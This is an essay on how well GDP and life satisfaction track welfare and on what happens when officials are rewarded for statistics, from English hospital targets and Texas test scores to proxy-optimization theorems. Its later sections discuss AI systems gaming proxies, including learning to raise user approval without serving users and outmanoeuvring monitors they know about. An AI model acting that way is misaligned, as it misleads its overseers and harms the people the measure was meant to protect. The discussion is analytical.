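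Smoking causes all three of these diseases. According to Oxford Population Health, *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA*, which covers 33 million death records, attributes nearly two thirds of the excess deaths among less-educated white Americans to smoking. In *Explaining the Widening Divides in US Midlife Mortality*, Foote, Meara and colleagues also point to smoking, but for a different reason. Death rates fell for graduates almost everywhere but diverged from place to place for everyone else. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that obesity doesn't fit this pattern because it varies widely among graduates too, whereas smoking is uniformly rare among them.

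The explanation affects what we can conclude about growth from this episode. Cigarettes often kill people decades after they start smoking, so many of the deaths in 2015 resulted from smoking in the 1970s and 1980s. If smoking is the main cause, the economy of the 2010s did less to shorten lives than the phrase "deaths of despair" suggests, and a government would have more reason to tax tobacco than to create jobs. But under either explanation, average income rose for a decade while survival worsened for most adults.

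The comparison by education has a selection problem like the one in the army records. As more people finish college, those who don't may be a poorer and sicker group than before. The researcher in the Harvard interview says that changes in who completes a degree don't fit the data. Case and Deaton tried to avoid the problem by following people born in the same years, but the share who said they had a degree kept rising long after the usual age for getting one, which they could not fully explain.

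Dividing people by education also hides other differences. Case and Deaton's first work on the subject drew attention to middle-aged white Americans. Axios' *Deaths of despair now highest among Black and Indigenous Americans* (2024) reports that their work overlooked even higher death rates from the same causes among American Indians and Alaska Natives.

The national figures have since improved. Life expectancy reached a record 79 years in 2024 (CDC, *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline*, 2026). Overdose deaths fell again in 2025, by almost 14%, to about 70,000 (CDC, *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025*, 2026). The overall death rate that year was 689.2 per 100,000, the lowest on record (Tsai, *Provisional Data*, 2026). The 8.5-year gap dates from the pandemic and has probably narrowed.

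But a country can set a record overall and still have a large gap within it. *Despite Declining Rates of Fatal Drug Overdoses, Inequities Persist Among Demographic Subgroups* (Planalp, 2026) finds that people with a high school diploma or less still accounted for a disproportionate share of overdoses in 2024. A researcher quoted by Boston University estimates that half a million of the Americans who died in 2023 would have lived if each education group had kept up the progress it was making twenty years earlier.

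### Life satisfaction and the Wellby

Because income and health can move in different directions, some economists prefer to ask people directly how their lives are going. A typical survey question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely)?" The polling company Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life on step 10 and the worst on step 0, and to say which step they are on.

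Supporters argue that a life satisfaction score covers everything that matters to the person answering, including things that no other statistic counts. It also lets people judge their own lives. In *Why public policy shouldn't be guided by master numbers*, the philosopher of science Alexandrova (2022) doubts that people weigh all their values before picking a number. Many probably answer in a few seconds.

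The Wellby, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, turns these answers into a quantity that governments can add up. One Wellby is one point on the scale for one person for one year, so a population's total is the sum of everyone's score in every year:

Wellbys = Σ (people) Σ (years) life satisfaction

The British Treasury accepts the Wellby in judging public spending, and its 2021 guidance values one at about £13,000. Suppose a new park raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from 7.0 to 7.2 for five years. That is 1,000 × 0.2 × 5 = 1,000 Wellbys, worth £13 million. A course of therapy that raises 100 depressed people from 3.0 to 4.5 for five years produces 750 Wellbys. If both cost the same, a planner counting Wellbys would build the park.

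Adding up Wellbys treats a one-point gain as equally valuable wherever it falls on the scale. It also values saving a life more when the person is more satisfied. If death counts as zero, an extra year of life adds eight Wellbys for someone at 8 but only four for someone at 4. A planner could correct for both with weights, but would then be making the judgments that the method was supposed to leave to the people surveyed.

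Alexandrova objects that the total hides conflicts between values. In one of her examples, a town is deciding whether to fund a library that would leave residents better informed but in worse mental health. An expert could report the effect in Wellbys, but residents' satisfaction ratings don't show how much they value being informed as citizens. Alexandrova would publish several indicators and let people argue about the conflict.

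Life satisfaction data have nonetheless revealed trouble that GDP did not. Egypt's economy grew by between about 4.5% and 7% a year from 2005 to 2010, and Tunisia's by 3% or more. Protests drove out Tunisia's president in January 2011 and Egypt's a month later. Gallup classes people as thriving if they put their present life on step 7 or higher and expect to be on step 8 or higher in five years. The share of Egyptians who were thriving fell from 29% in 2005 to about 11% in 2010. In Tunisia, the share fell by 10 percentage points in two years.

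The share of people "thriving" depends on a threshold, so it can exaggerate a change, as a poverty headcount can. Egypt's average score on the ladder fell by roughly half a point, which is less dramatic but still large for a whole country. *Unhappy Development* (Arampatzi and colleagues, 2018) found lower life satisfaction among people in the region who were unhappy with their living standards, had poor job prospects or needed connections to get ahead. None of these problems would necessarily slow GDP growth. But analysts looked closely at these two countries because they had revolutions, so the cases don't show how often a fall in satisfaction leads to unrest.

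### The Easterlin paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin found in 1974 that richer Americans reported being happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier between 1946 and 1970, although incomes had grown considerably. This is known as the Easterlin paradox, because if money makes people happier, growth should have raised average happiness.

Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their income by comparison with others. A raise moves someone up relative to the neighbors only if the neighbors don't get the same raise. People also get used to what they have. If this is right, a government that raises everyone's income would do little to raise life satisfaction.

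Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), with data from many more countries. They found a correlation of more than 0.8 between a country's average satisfaction and the logarithm of its GDP per person. The slope was similar whether they compared people within a country, compared countries, or followed countries over time. In Japan, often the leading example of the paradox, the wording of the survey's answers had changed several times. During periods when the wording stayed the same, satisfaction mostly rose with income.

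They found a slope of about 0.35 standard deviations of satisfaction for each unit of log income. On a scale from 0 to 10, one standard deviation is roughly two points, so doubling a country's income should raise its average satisfaction by about half a point. A decade of growth at 2% a year should raise it by only 0.14. The difference between two surveys of 1,000 people each has a standard error of about 0.09, so a rise that small could easily go unnoticed. Many countries where satisfaction appears flat may have too little data to show a rise.

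That answer doesn't work for the United States, where income per person roughly doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-2000s while average happiness stayed flat or fell slightly. Stevenson and Wolfers accept this as an exception. Easterlin and colleagues added a bigger exception, China, in *China's Life Satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012). Chinese GDP per person rose at least fourfold in those years, but satisfaction fell in the 1990s as state firms laid off workers and the old safety net disappeared. It then recovered only partly.

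Easterlin also argued that his critics mixed up short-run and long-run effects. Happiness drops in a recession and rebounds in a recovery, so a study covering ten years may find a link with income that vanishes over thirty. This is a fair criticism of some of the evidence over time, but it does not explain why people in rich countries such as Denmark report so much more satisfaction than people in poor ones such as Malawi. If only comparisons with neighbors mattered, average answers in the two countries should be similar.

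### When people change how they use the scale

An average can also stay flat because people's standards for each score have changed. Someone with a small house and a reliable job might have rated their life an 8 in 1960, while someone with the same life today might rate it a 6 because they have seen how much better others live.

*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2025) uses old American surveys to test whether people's satisfaction can rise while the published average stays flat. The surveys asked people to rate both their present life and their life some years earlier. Suppose the average rating was 6.5 in both 1960 and 1965, but people in 1965 rated their life five years earlier at 6.0. If they remember correctly, the life they rated 6.5 in 1960 is one they now rate 6.0, so their satisfaction has risen by half a point although the published average has not changed.

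Prati and Senik link such comparisons over several decades and conclude that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, about in line with GDP, health and education. If they are right, much of the American paradox comes from how people use the scale. The same effect could also explain why Ukrainians report about as much satisfaction as before the full-scale Russian invasion.

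The corrected American trend relies on people remembering their past satisfaction accurately. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), by the same two economists, compared the life satisfaction that people in Britain, Germany and France remembered with what they had reported at the time. On average, people understated their past satisfaction and so overstated their improvement. That paper treats the mismatch as an error of memory, while the later one treats it as a change in how people use the scale. Both probably happen, and retrospective ratings alone can't separate them, so the corrected American trend is likely to be too steep.

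Other researchers have studied how people differ in their use of the response scale at a single time. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave about 3,350 people questions that should have the same answer for everyone. Those who chose higher numbers on these questions probably tended to choose higher numbers on others too. The differences were substantial and varied with people's backgrounds, and correcting for them changed some results about wellbeing but not others.

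Average scores can mislead even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Suppose everyone in one town answers 7, while in another town half answer 5 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. But if the step from 7 to 8 is three times as large as the other steps, the second town's true average is 7.5. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that many published rankings of groups could be reversed in this way.

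People's behavior suggests that the steps on a satisfaction scale are not very uneven. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald followed tens of thousands of people for years. The lower people rated their job, partner or neighborhood, the more likely they were to leave, in a nearly straight-line relationship. This makes extreme differences in the size of the steps unlikely, although it doesn't prove that one person's 7 equals another's.

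These doubts matter most for comparisons over decades or between cultures. They matter much less in a trial that randomly assigns people to two groups and surveys both in the same month, because both groups should use the scale in the same way unless the program being tested changes how participants use it. For example, a planner rewarded for raising Wellbys could persuade people to expect less from life, which would raise their scores without improving anything else. AI systems trained on their users' approval could similarly learn to raise approval without serving users better.

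### What a correlation between countries cannot show

The correlation of 0.96 in Jones and Klenow's data describes countries as they were, so it doesn't show that a policy chosen because it raises GDP will also raise welfare. Suppose that across five hypothetical countries, each doubling of income goes with one more point of life satisfaction. If every country then lengthens its working week, raising income by 10% and lowering satisfaction by 0.3 points, the correlation stays the same even though satisfaction has fallen in all five.

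| Country | Income before | Satisfaction before | Income after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | 4.0 | $5,500 | 3.7 |
| B | $10,000 | 5.0 | $11,000 | 4.7 |
| C | $20,000 | 6.0 | $22,000 | 5.7 |
| D | $40,000 | 7.0 | $44,000 | 6.7 |
| E | $80,000 | 8.0 | $88,000 | 7.7 |

The correlation between log income and satisfaction is exactly 1 both before and after the change, although people in every country are less satisfied afterwards. Someone forecasting from the first two columns would have expected 10% more income to raise satisfaction by 0.14. If only country C had lengthened its week, the correlation would have fallen to 0.99, and C would have looked like an ordinary country slightly below the line.

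The forecast fails because the pattern between countries reflects everything that usually comes with being rich, such as clean water, hospitals and honest courts. Money pays for some of these, and good government may produce both the wealth and the things that come with it. A longer working week raises income without providing any of them.

An optimizer choosing between policies in country C might find that better schools raise income by 3% and life satisfaction by 0.1 points, that a commuter railway raises them by 2% and 0.2 points, and that a longer working week raises income by 10% but lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points. If its target is income, it will pick the longer working week, even if income and satisfaction have moved closely together elsewhere.

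Long-run growth within countries is better evidence than a comparison between countries at one point in time. Jones and Klenow find a correlation of 0.97 between the growth of income and the growth of welfare in their nine countries. Real governments chose the policies behind that growth, which counts in GDP's favour, but they also had to satisfy voters, unions and health ministries. Most of them would have rejected a plan that raised GDP but obviously sacrificed lives or leisure. The correlation therefore describes what happened to welfare when GDP grew under those constraints.

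A more direct test would compare policies instead of countries. Researchers could collect programs that governments have evaluated in randomized trials and check whether those that raised incomes the most also improved health and life satisfaction the most. Even a strong correlation would be evidence only about programs that officials found acceptable enough to try.

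## What happened when officials were rewarded for a statistic

Most of the governments behind those correlations had several goals, but some officials have faced narrower demands. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over waiting times, schools in Chicago and Texas were graded on their pupils' test scores, and Chinese provincial leaders could miss a promotion if too many people died in accidents. In each case researchers could compare the rewarded figure with other evidence, such as data from a neighboring country, an earlier class of pupils or a second set of records.

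### A job with a measured half and an unmeasured half

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard theory of such cases. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching writing and encouraging curiosity and creative thinking so they could drill the basic skills on the test.

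Let t₁ be a teacher's effort on tested skills and t₂ the effort on everything else. The school sees only a test result, x = t₁ + error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *a* for each unit of x. One more unit of tested teaching is worth B₁, and one more unit of the rest is worth B₂. For each unit that the bonus adds to t₁, the teacher takes *k* units away from t₂. If the test has no error, the best bonus is

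a = B₁ − k × B₂

The best bonus equals the value of the extra tested teaching minus the value of what it displaces. If B₁ is $30 and B₂ is $40, the best bonus is $30 when the two kinds of teaching don't compete (k = 0), $10 when k is 0.5, and zero when k is 0.75. If k is higher still, the school would do better to penalize high scores. If work on one kind of skill makes the other easier to teach, k is negative and the best bonus is more than $30.

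Errors in the test weaken the best bonus further, because teachers dislike pay that depends on luck. With the simplest costs of effort, the formula becomes

a = (B₁ − k × B₂) / [1 + rσ² × (1 − k²)]

where r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. With k at 0.5 and rσ² at 1, the $10 bonus falls to about $5.70.

Weak rewards are therefore best when the measured task displaces a lot of unmeasured work, when the unmeasured work is valuable, or when the measure is noisy. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract sometimes has no bonus at all. Their example is a building contractor who can shift attention freely between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and working carefully, which the homeowner can't. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any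 bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's attention away from careful work.

That result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that workers enjoy their work up to a point, so someone on a fixed wage still does some work and is willing to divide their effort among tasks as the employer asks. A fixed wage would be useless if workers did nothing without a bonus.

The simple formula also leaves out cheating. A footnote in the paper mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

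### Four ways to meet one target

From 2001, England's health department published a rating of zero to three stars for each public hospital, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Waiting times were among the few targets that counted most. Managers of hospitals that did badly could be fired, and hospitals that did well got more freedom from central control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

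A hospital that must have nobody waiting more than 12 months for surgery on March 31 might have 40 patients who will pass that limit. It could operate on them in extra sessions. It could free up surgeons by cancelling follow-up clinics, which no target covers. It could class the 40 as temporarily unfit for surgery, which removes them from the list the target covers. Or a clerk could change the dates. In each case, the hospital reports zero to the ministry. Although other evidence can show which of these happened, Bevan and Hood point out that the ministry can't tell from the reported figure unless it knows how honest its hospitals are.

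| Response | What happens to the figure | Evidence that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | It is true, and people are better off | Records that nobody is rewarded for show the same gain, and other results hold up |
| Neglect of what is unmeasured | It is true, but something outside it gets worse | Outcomes without a target decline, or a test without stakes shows a smaller gain |
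| Moving cases across a threshold | It is true under the rules | The changes are concentrated among cases near the line |
| False reporting | It is false | A second record of the same events disagrees |

One hospital can do all four in the same month, so researchers usually have to estimate how much of each took place.

### Shorter waits in England

The reported gains were large. According to Bevan and Hood, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as waiting more than 12 months for planned surgery, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

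Scotland makes a good comparison with England because the two countries had a common health policy until 1999, when Scotland took charge of its own health service. Scotland kept some waiting-time goals but did not fire managers who missed them. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, measured how waits changed in England after 2000 and subtracted the change in Scotland, which removes any trend the two countries shared. On this estimate, the English policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, by 55 days.

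The estimates imply that more than half of this difference came from waits getting longer in Scotland. The result therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would otherwise have lengthened too. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed the Scottish pattern, which makes that assumption plausible.

The economists then looked for the other responses. English hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment than the comparison predicted and put 8% more on their lists, so they had not shortened the lists by turning people away. They admitted as many emergency patients as before and did not send people home sooner, and death rates did not rise. But hospitals did manipulate the lists to some extent, by suspending or removing patients.

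*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the four-hour target for emergency departments shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%. Every English hospital had the same target, so there was no control group. Instead, the researchers used the tall spike at four hours in the graph of waiting times. They estimated the smooth curve that the graph would have followed without the target, then compared deaths among patients around the spike with the number expected from the curve.

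The method assumes that staff did not choose which patients to hurry based on their chances of survival. Gruber and colleagues compared the patient characteristics they could observe and found no difference. They also tested whether patients lived because they were seen sooner or because more of them were admitted to a ward. The effect on deaths varied with how much a group's waits had changed, but not with how much its chances of admission had changed, which suggests that the shorter waits were responsible. The reduction in deaths shrank over time, to 3% after one year.

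### What the targets left out

The comparison with Scotland could detect neglect only in the outcomes the economists examined. At one large hospital, managers met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that this is probably an underestimate. National death rates would not have shown this harm.

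The overall star ratings also left out much about the quality of care. A study that Bevan and Hood cited found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care, so even a three-star hospital could contain a dangerous department.

Researchers had two measures of what pupils in the Texas schools had learned. The state gave its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, from third grade upward and rated schools mainly on how many pupils passed. The Houston Press reported that the pass rate had risen since 1994 from 60% to 84% in mathematics and from 76% to 87% in reading. Some Texan pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Only a sample of each state's pupils take this test, and no results are published for individual schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare a class for it.

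*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on the national test. Texan fourth graders improved significantly more in mathematics on the national test than fourth graders elsewhere, so some of the progress was real. But their gain was smaller than on the state test, and Texan eighth graders showed no such advantage. The results differed most on the gap between white pupils and others, which was shrinking fast on the state test but was large and slightly growing on the national test.

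If pupils had learned more mathematics, both tests should have shown it. The difference suggests that schools taught the content and format of the state test at the expense of the rest of the subject. Part of the difference could be innocent, because the two tests cover different material and pupils may not try hard on one that doesn't count. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that another team at the same research institute had just praised Texas for its gains on the national test, so even results on the unrewarded test were open to dispute.

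### Pupils and patients near the line

A pass rate, like a poverty headcount, improves only when someone crosses a threshold, so teachers rewarded for pass rates gain most by working with pupils just below the pass mark.

*Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) examined test scores in Chicago, which began holding schools and pupils to fixed standards in 1996. The federal No Child Left Behind Act did the same in 2002. The paper compared fifth graders who took the tests just after each reform with earlier fifth graders who had started from similar scores. Reading and mathematics scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range, but the weakest pupils gained nothing, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

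The pattern across pupils identifies the cause. Better teaching for everyone would have raised the weakest pupils' scores too, and there is no obvious reason why widespread cheating would have left them out. Related results for sixth graders suggest that the choice of standard determines which pupils get a teacher's time. Neal and Schanzenbach also quote a press report in which a teacher said, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teacher was also told to cross off those who would pass anyway and to work with the rest.

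The pupils in the middle learned more, at least of what the test covered. A city-wide average would have risen, and only a breakdown by earlier scores shows which pupils were left out of the improvement.

English hospitals had to get patients admitted in an emergency into a bed within 12 hours, and some met this limit by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until emergency department staff were sure of seeing them within the four-hour limit. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. There were strong allegations that some had moved their depots from the countryside to towns, which lets ambulances reach more calls within eight minutes but makes rural patients wait longer.

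The four-hour limit also led doctors to admit extra patients to wards just before time ran out, and those patients received very little further treatment. Gruber and colleagues call these placeholder admissions. They raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. If the researchers are right about why the death rate fell, the target saved lives by getting people seen sooner, and the extra patients gained nothing from being admitted.

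### Figures that changed only on paper

Inspectors found that staff at about a third of English ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of calls answered normally falls gradually with each later minute, but the records of such a service could show a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it.

A spike can occur without false reporting. The emergency departments had one at four hours, and much of it came from staff actually moving patients on before the deadline. Distinguishing the two cases required a second source, which was an inspection of the records for the ambulances and the patients' later survival for the emergency departments.

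Patient surveys can also serve as a second source. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been dealt with in that time. People are poor judges of how long they have waited, so their errors may explain some of the 19-point gap, but probably not all of it.

Hospitals seem to have reported waiting lists for surgery more honestly. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospitals in 2002 found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, but deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three.

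Official figures can mislead even when nobody makes threats or lies. In *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007), Propper, Sutton and colleagues found that Scotland's published waiting list for December 2002 left out 28% of the people waiting. Official rules excluded patients who had postponed treatment, those whose cases had low priority, and some other groups. The published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than nine months by early 2004, but the share was more than 10% when the economists added the excluded patients back.

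China tied careers to numbers more directly. *Promotion incentives in the public sector* (2015) summarizes research showing that provincial and city officials were more likely to be promoted if their economies grew fast. This doesn't prove that the reward made them work harder, since the Communist Party may have promoted people who were already good at their jobs. And where officials help produce the growth figures, a high number may reflect manipulation rather than effort or ability, as the falsified national statistics of other countries suggest.

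The evidence on accidents is clearer. In 2004 China's central government began setting each province a "death ceiling" for each category of accidental death, and officials who exceeded a ceiling damaged their chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared reported deaths with these ceilings. If a province's ceiling is 500, chance alone should make 503 deaths about as likely as 497. Instead, in every category, reported totals just below the ceiling were much more common than totals just above it.

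Fisman and Wang take this as a sign of manipulation. Part of the break could reflect a real drop in deaths, because a governor with 495 deaths in November might close the most dangerous mines until January. But officials can't control fatal accidents to within a few deaths, so a sharp break is hard to explain unless someone adjusted the count. Counting deaths from hospital or burial records would show how many the official count left out.

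Provinces that also rewarded city officials for safety reported larger falls in accidental deaths. Fisman and Wang suggest that incentives at the two levels reinforced each other. That could mean more inspections, or more people with a reason to hide deaths, and it isn't possible to tell which from the reported totals. In an article from the American Economic Association, Fisman declined to call strong incentives good or bad. He advised anyone who designs them to think like the safety inspector, who can respond by making workplaces safer or by manipulating the measure.

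### Why the waiting-time targets worked

The clearest successes came where the measure was close to what people wanted. Patients complain about waiting, so a real reduction in waiting times benefits them directly, and in an emergency it can also save a life. A test score, by contrast, covers only a sample of what a pupil knows, so a school can raise scores without improving pupils' knowledge of untested material.

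English hospitals met the waiting-time target largely by treating more people, which was useful in itself and was easier because the government was spending more on health. Propper and colleagues found that the target's estimated effect shrank when they allowed for staff numbers, but did not disappear. In the formula above, extra money and staff lower k, because a hospital that can hire another surgeon doesn't have to take one from the follow-up clinic.

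The timing of the targets also helped. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* gives the maximum wait as 18 months in 2000, 15 in 2002, 12 in 2003, 9 in 2004 and 6 in 2005. A hospital that kept many patients waiting just under one limit would have had too many over the next, so it had less to gain from doing this. The government had also announced the schedule in advance, so an English manager who beat a target early was not given a harder one for doing so. Soviet planners, by contrast, often based next year's target on this year's output, which taught factory directors never to exceed the plan by much.

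*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared hospitals in England and Wales, which had similar funding and organization before 2001. After that, the main difference was how each country treated hospitals that missed their targets. Waits fell in England relative to Wales, so the consequences of missing a target mattered, not just its publication. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the threat of dismissal from that of publicity, because England introduced both together.

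Official checking explains less of the success than one might expect. Bevan and Hood report that there was no systematic audit of the figures behind the ratings, a gap they call an "audit hole", and suspect that ministers preferred not to look. But patients know if they are still waiting for surgery after 13 months, and they can complain to a newspaper. Few people outside an ambulance service can tell whether a crew took eight minutes or eight and a half. That may be why inspectors found altered times at a third of ambulance services, while auditors found deliberate misreporting at only 3 of 41 hospitals.

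Propper and colleagues could also check the result against records that neither government used to judge performance. The ratings were based on waiting lists, but each hospital also recorded how long patients had waited when it admitted them. The targets reduced long waits in both sources. The share of people waiting more than six months fell by about 20%, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60%. The researchers valued the waiting time saved beyond six months at £58 million a year, or 0.1% of the health service's budget. This is a minimum, because it leaves out everyone whose wait was already shorter than six months.

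### Hospital managers and AI systems

The same conflict between tasks would arise if an AI system scheduled a hospital's surgery. The hospital would still have a limited number of surgeons, beds and clinic hours, even though software doesn't get tired, so each hour spent on new eye patients would leave one less for follow-ups. The amount displaced, k, would depend more on the hospital than on the software. Thresholds would also have the same effect, since a pass mark rewards the same choice of pupils whether a teacher or a program makes it.

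Weakening the reward doesn't work as easily for AI. A smaller bonus changes what a teacher does because the teacher also cares about other things, such as whether pupils enjoy reading. An optimizer whose only objective is the test score will choose the same plan whether each point is worth $1 or $100, because scaling every plan's score equally doesn't change their ranking. If the reward is zero, every plan scores the same, so the optimizer has no reason to choose the plan a conscientious employee on a fixed wage would. The weight on a measure matters only if the objective includes something to weigh against it, such as a penalty or a second goal. Training has to give an AI system these other considerations, which teachers already have.

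The theory's risk argument for weak rewards does not apply to AI systems. Unlike teachers, they don't need extra pay to accept a bonus that depends on luck, so r is zero. If risk were the only concern, an AI system could safely be given much stronger incentives than a person. But the argument from displaced work still applies, and with B₁ at $30, B₂ at $40 and k at 0.75, the best reward is still zero.

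Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies don't depend on the worker's motives. An employer can restrict what a worker does when the results are hard to measure, and can split a job so that one person has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. A hospital could let software fill the slots for new patients while a doctor controls the follow-up clinics. This protects follow-up appointments only if the software can't take rooms and staff from those clinics.

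Much of what investigators learned in England came from people who spoke up or at least hid nothing. St George's, a London hospital, twice reported its own run of failures in heart and lung transplants and stopped operating before the government withdrew its approval. Bevan and Hood also cite a finding that nursing home inspectors seldom leave without a useful tip from staff. When an AI system makes the decision, there may be no staff member able to give such a tip. But designers can log every action the system takes and, unlike with a hospital manager, run the same system with and without the reward to compare its behavior.

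Bevan and Hood propose making checks less predictable, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. Their example is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method later tested on the records of deaths would have identified him in 1988 had it been in use. But Shipman seems to have stopped killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so if he had known the threshold for an alarm, he would probably have stayed below it. Testing a monitoring method for an AI system on old data has the same weakness, because the people in the data did not know about the method and the AI system might.

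## What stronger optimization does to an incomplete measure

An English hospital met its waiting-time target once no patient had waited longer than the limit, and its managers could then turn to other work. An AI system told to raise a number as far as possible never reaches a point where it has done enough. Researchers have modeled mathematically how such a system affects things the number doesn't measure.

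### A proxy that omits some of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as L attributes that people value. A state s assigns a level to each attribute, and the state's true value, U(s), rises with each level. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if c(s), its cost minus the budget, is zero or less. Raising any attribute raises c(s), and each attribute k has a lowest possible level, b(k). An optimizer is given a proxy for U(s) that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and changes the state step by step until the proxy can rise no further.

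Theorem 1 concerns the state s* where the optimizer finally settles, if it settles at all:

s*(k) = b(k) for every attribute k that the proxy omits

Every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose the optimizer has stopped while some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. It could cut that attribute slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the optimizer had not finished. This argument holds however the optimizer searches, and its objective doesn't have to penalize the omitted attributes.

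In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system recommends online content, and its designers measure advertising revenue and engagement but not diversity or the well-being of the community. The same arithmetic applies to a government. Let A be income, B schooling, C unpaid care and D leisure, none of which can fall below zero. True value is U = A + B + C + D. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the one before. The country starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of care and leisure but little income or schooling. Its government tells an AI system to maximize A + B.

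| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small cut in leisure raises income by about seven times as much, so the trade is well worth making. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the cut and the gain are equal. By (7, 7, 1, 1), each small gain in income requires a cut in leisure seven times as large.

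Officials who ran a trial until the proxy reached 10 would have seen true value rise throughout, by an average of half a point for each point of the proxy. Extrapolating from this trend, they would have predicted a true value of about 22 when the proxy reached 14.1. The true value at that point is also 14.1, which is lower than before the trial began. It falls by 4 points as the proxy goes from 10 to 14, and by another 1.9 as the proxy goes from 14 to 14.1. Anyone watching only the proxy would see little change during this last, steepest loss.

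A floor under C and D limits the damage. If the system must keep each at 3 or more, it stops at (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), with a true value of 18.8. With a floor of 1, the true value ends at 16, where it started. A floor of 5 happens to give the best possible result, and a floor of 7 prevents any change. In each case, care and leisure end up at the floor, so someone has to measure both and choose the level well.

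### How much worse things can get

In the example, the loss is limited because care and leisure cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 covers cases where omitted attributes can fall much further. Its condition is that, for every number u, the set

{s : c(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction ends up with a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when incomplete proxies can do unlimited harm. For any level of true value u, however low, any incomplete proxy and any attribute that it omits, there is a threshold with the following property. If the attribute can fall below the threshold, full optimization of the proxy brings true value down to u or lower.

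A limit made of squares can't show this, because negative numbers have positive squares, so cutting leisure below zero would free no resources. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026), a philosopher's analysis of the model, uses an exponential limit instead. People value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, so true value is x + y, and the possible states are those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The proxy is happiness alone. If beauty can't fall below 0, the optimizer raises x to 4.25, and true value is also 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the optimizer takes it there to raise happiness by another 0.07, and true value drops to −5.7.

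### Neth's objections

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but considers the condition in Theorem 2 both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm. If happiness and beauty both start at 2 and neither can fall below 0, maximizing happiness raises true value from 4 to 4.25. If both started at 3, the same optimizer would lower true value from 6 to 4.25.

The condition is too strong because it can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Average life satisfaction, for example, can't fall below zero on the usual scale, so Theorem 2 would not apply if that were the true measure of welfare. Yet optimizing a bad proxy could still lower it. Neth illustrates this by converting true value into a score between 0 and 1 that ranks every state in the same order. The optimizer makes the same choices and ends in the same bad state, although the condition no longer holds.

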